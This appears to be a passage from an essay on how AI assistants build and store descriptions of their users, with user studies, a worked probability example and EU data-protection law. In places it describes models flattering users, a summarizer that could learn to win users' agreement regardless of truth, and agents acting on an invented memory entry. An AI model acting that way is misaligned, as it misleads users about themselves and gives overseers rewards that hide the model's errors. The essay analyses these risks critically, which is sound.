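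They add that instructions can trigger a bad habit the executor already has without mentioning it. For example, if a generator overpraises anyone it knows to be a writer, the summarizer can get it to flatter Dana by writing "Dana writes short stories".

### Forer's students

Users may judge a description of themselves accurate even when it would also fit many other people. In Forer's 1949 experiment, 39 students filled in a personality questionnaire and expected individual results. A week later, they all received the same 13 general statements, such as that the student had a good deal of unused ability, and rated their accuracy at 4.3 out of 5 on average.

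The students had the full report and checked whether each statement fitted them. Most statements did, but the students couldn't tell from one report that it would have fitted their classmates equally well.

Later experiments, which Dickson and Kelly reviewed in 1985, found that people rate such a text more highly when it is mostly favourable and when they believe it is about them in particular. A flattering description in an assistant's memory meets both conditions.

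The effect carries over to text that people believe comes from AI. In an experiment in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), people received predictions about themselves and rated positive ones as more valid, personalized, reliable and useful. The predictions were fictitious, so greater accuracy can't explain the higher ratings.

*Divination by Prompt* (2026) found similar reactions on Chinese social media, where many users who gave an opinion on DeepSeek's fortune-telling called it accurate, sometimes "scarily" so. The paper attributes this partly to the Barnum effect, another name for what Forer observed, and partly to people being more likely to post about successes. The posts therefore can't show how often readers are fooled.

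People notice a description that is the reverse of the truth. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a language model answered questions in each participant's place. Participants easily identified an "Anti-User" version with the opposite of their values. They also often recognized their own way of thinking in a version that was given only 19 scores from their answers to a values questionnaire. A harder test would be to have participants tell their own description from another participant's, which would show how much of that recognition was personal.

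### People reviewing their own profiles

*Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and Marshall, 2026) reports the most detailed test. Twenty employees of one organization exported 90 days of meeting transcripts and work chats. OpenAI's o1 used these to rate each person from 1 to 5 on 92 statements about how they communicate. The employees rated themselves on the same statements, then compared their scores with the model's, which came with its reasons and quotations from their own conversations.

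The AI's profiles were flattering. On average, they scored people 1.69 points higher than the people scored themselves for preciseness, which covers being structured and thoughtful, and 0.40 points lower for verbal aggressiveness. For preciseness, the average size of the disagreement was also 1.69 points, so the model can hardly have rated anyone lower than they rated themselves. The employees discussed these differences trait by trait:

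| Outcome | Number of reviews |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI from the start | 141 |
| Kept their own rating and rejected the AI's | 142 |
| Settled on something in between | 42 |
| Changed their rating to match the AI's | 31 |
| Unclear | 55 |

When people disagreed with the AI and reached a decision, they rejected its rating 66% of the time. This is the best evidence that readers can resist a flattering profile, but the conditions were unusually good. The employees could check the evidence, received $100 for a two-hour session, and had committed to a rating before they saw the AI's, whereas Dana reads an assistant's memory page without first describing herself.

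The cases in which people moved towards the AI's assessment are harder to interpret. One employee decided, "maybe I'm just a little harsh on myself", after reading quoted examples of structured communication. The examples may have reminded this person of a real strength. But structure was one of the traits the model overrated, so the person may just have accepted a compliment. Some changes were unflattering, as when one employee admitted underestimating their own tension. Shang and colleagues don't report how many ratings went up and how many went down.

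Employees also agreed with ratings that were based on no evidence. When o1 found no example of a trait, the system scored the behaviour as absent by default, which for anger meant the lowest score. One person called this result "very reflective of me". Few people lose their temper in recorded meetings, so the score may well have been true of this person, but it would also have fitted most of the other employees.

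### What "yes, that is me" is worth

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to judge conclusions that a model had drawn from their chat histories. Each participant picked six that stood out, and the researchers' tool added the six it ranked as most sensitive. Participants rated 77% of the 215 conclusions accurate, 7% neutral and 16% inaccurate.

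The users' objections were specific and probably right. The model had attributed a detail from a job advertisement to the person who pasted it in, and had given another person the wrong name. A third complained that it had turned a single request into a habit: "I only asked you one time." In cases like these, users know things about themselves that checking the description against their history can't reveal.

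The 77% figure is less informative. One participant said the tool had revealed "a lot of things that maybe I wouldn't have been aware of". That is welcome if those things were true, but the participant had little to check them against. Monteiro and colleagues could have mixed in conclusions about other participants and measured how often people accepted those too. LinkedIn's staff survey also lacked this control.

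The value of a yes depends on how often people also say yes to a false claim. Suppose that 80% of the claims in a description are true, and that people respond to two types of claim as follows (all the response rates are invented):

| | Concrete fact, such as a job | Flattering trait |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes when the claim is true | 95% | 90% |
| Says yes when the claim is false | 5% | 70% |
| Chance that the claim is true after a yes | 99% | 84% |
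| Chance that the claim is true after a no | 17% | 57% |

If Dana confirms that she is a nurse, she almost certainly is one, but if she confirms that she is a gifted writer, the chance that it is true rises only from 80% to 84%. A denial would be more informative in this example, because it would roughly double the chance that the compliment is false, from 20% to 43%.

Dana's answer is a good check on the false claim that she has coeliac disease, and on many stereotypes, because a nurse who prefers shares knows that she doesn't prefer savings accounts. It is a poor check on flattery, and it won't reveal what the description leaves out, such as the plot hole in her story, unless she happens to think of it. She would also honestly confirm that she accepts financial advice without checking it, regardless of how the generator used that fact.

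If developers rewarded the summarizer each time a person said yes to its description, these weaknesses would get worse, because the summarizer would learn to write descriptions that people accept whether or not they are true.

### Finding and correcting mistakes in everyday use

In both experiments, the researchers showed participants the profile, but in ordinary use people have to look for it themselves. Dash and colleagues found that only 25 of 80 ChatGPT users had ever explicitly asked it to change its memory. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) traced 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates to a direct command from the user, although OpenAI told users on its help page at the time that they controlled what ChatGPT remembered. These figures count requests made in conversation, not visits to the memory page, so they don't show how many people read their stored memories.

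Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, point out that checking memories one at a time only works if users first discover what the system has stored. They collected 179 incidents from 146 people recruited because they had wanted an AI to forget something, so the survey can't show how common that experience is. Earlier studies they review found that users have an incomplete picture of what assistants remember and often misunderstand what deleting data does.

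One study in their review found that people thought better of a chatbot with memory when they could see the memory, and worse of it when they couldn't. This gives companies a reason to display memories, but a memory page could also increase Dana's trust in an assistant before she has checked any entries.

Xu and colleagues built a system that lets users choose categories of information the assistant should never store. The 15 people who tried it found it clearer and more trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards. A rule against storing health information would keep "Dana has coeliac disease" out of memory, but not "Dana is a gifted writer", because the categories cover what people consider sensitive, which rarely includes compliments.

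Some false entries are easy to overlook even on a memory page. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes an assistant that suggested audiobooks read by their authors. The user ignored the suggestion and asked about a passport. Its memory system, LangMem, still recorded a preference for author-read audiobooks and cited a choice the user had never made. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four agents tested followed the invented preference without checking with the user. Someone skimming a long list might not question such an entry, because it is plausible and seems unimportant.

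In an example from Sun and colleagues, a model told an invented software engineer that his apartment had "a modern and functional design", though he had said nothing about where he lived. That description is even harder to dispute, because many people would accept it about their own home.

Users may never see other entries. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) found that some AI companions store both what the user said and their own conclusions about the user and the relationship, and change these records in ways that users may not see. Jarin and colleagues' audit, described earlier, also found that the memories visible to users showed less than the assistants had stored.

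A correction also has to last. One participant in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) said that a companion agent understood a correction at once but "later it would forget again". A summarizer that rewrites descriptions from the full history could have the same problem. If Dana deletes "has coeliac disease" but her nine requests for gluten-free recipes stay in the history, the next update may restore the deleted statement. The system would have to store the correction in her history, and the summarizer would need to be trained to follow it.

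Even a lasting edit may not change the recommendations. *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation* (2024), a review, called research on generating, editing and using text profiles "still nascent". *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) tested edits written by a language model rather than by users, and had to allow longer profiles before a new preference changed the recommendations. Someone who corrects a short profile and sees the same recommendations has little reason to correct it again.

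Users may also dislike the results of their own corrections. Shang and colleagues had the 20 employees rank unlabelled replies to imagined work situations. Replies based on the AI's profile came first 42.5% of the time, replies with no profile 32.5%, and replies based on the employees' own ratings 25%. The AI's profile came with excerpts from real conversations, which may explain its lead. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that replacing the AI's view with the user's own improves the answers.

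### The legal duty of accuracy

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The company must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data, and must be able to show that it complies. People can demand corrections under a separate right to rectification. A stored description of Dana, including the parts a model guessed, is personal data.

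The duty of accuracy applies whether or not Dana notices a mistake. So a company that trains a summarizer without checking the summarizer's claims could have trouble defending itself by arguing that users can edit the summaries, particularly since claims can be checked automatically. The law is also stricter than a downstream reward, which doesn't penalize a false statement that predicts well.

The right to rectification is harder to use against inferred traits than against recorded facts, because the person asking for a correction has to prove that the data are wrong. A user can prove her occupation with a payslip, but no document shows that she isn't "cautious with money". If a summarizer inferred this trait from thousands of tokens of conversation, she may not know what evidence to dispute.

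Accuracy also depends on the purpose of the data. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. But it added that the candidate couldn't use the right to rectification to correct wrong answers, because the exam script was meant to record what he knew at the time. A company could try a similar argument about "Dana probably prefers savings accounts", which may be an accurate record of a prediction even if the prediction is wrong. The argument would be much weaker for "Dana has coeliac disease", which is worded as a fact.

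Complaints about chatbots have mostly concerned what they generate about people, not stored descriptions of their users. Fortune (2024) reported that in April 2024 the privacy organization noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority about ChatGPT, which had given a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could prevent the error only by blocking all information about that person. Decision Marketing's *Germans back fight against ChatGPT data inaccuracies* reports a warning that general disclaimers about AI mistakes are not enough when false information concerns an individual. In another complaint, the privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik accused OpenAI of mishandling his rights of access and rectification.

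OpenAI's technical objection is much weaker for a stored description. A company can find and delete "Dana has coeliac disease" because it is a line in a file, whereas a false date of birth may come from a model's weights, where no one can simply look it up and change it. The company must also stop the summarizer from writing the line again.

Dana can't use rectification to change "accepts financial advice without checking it", because the sentence is true. She would have to ask the company to delete it or object to how the company uses it, and she would first have to suspect that it was harming her.
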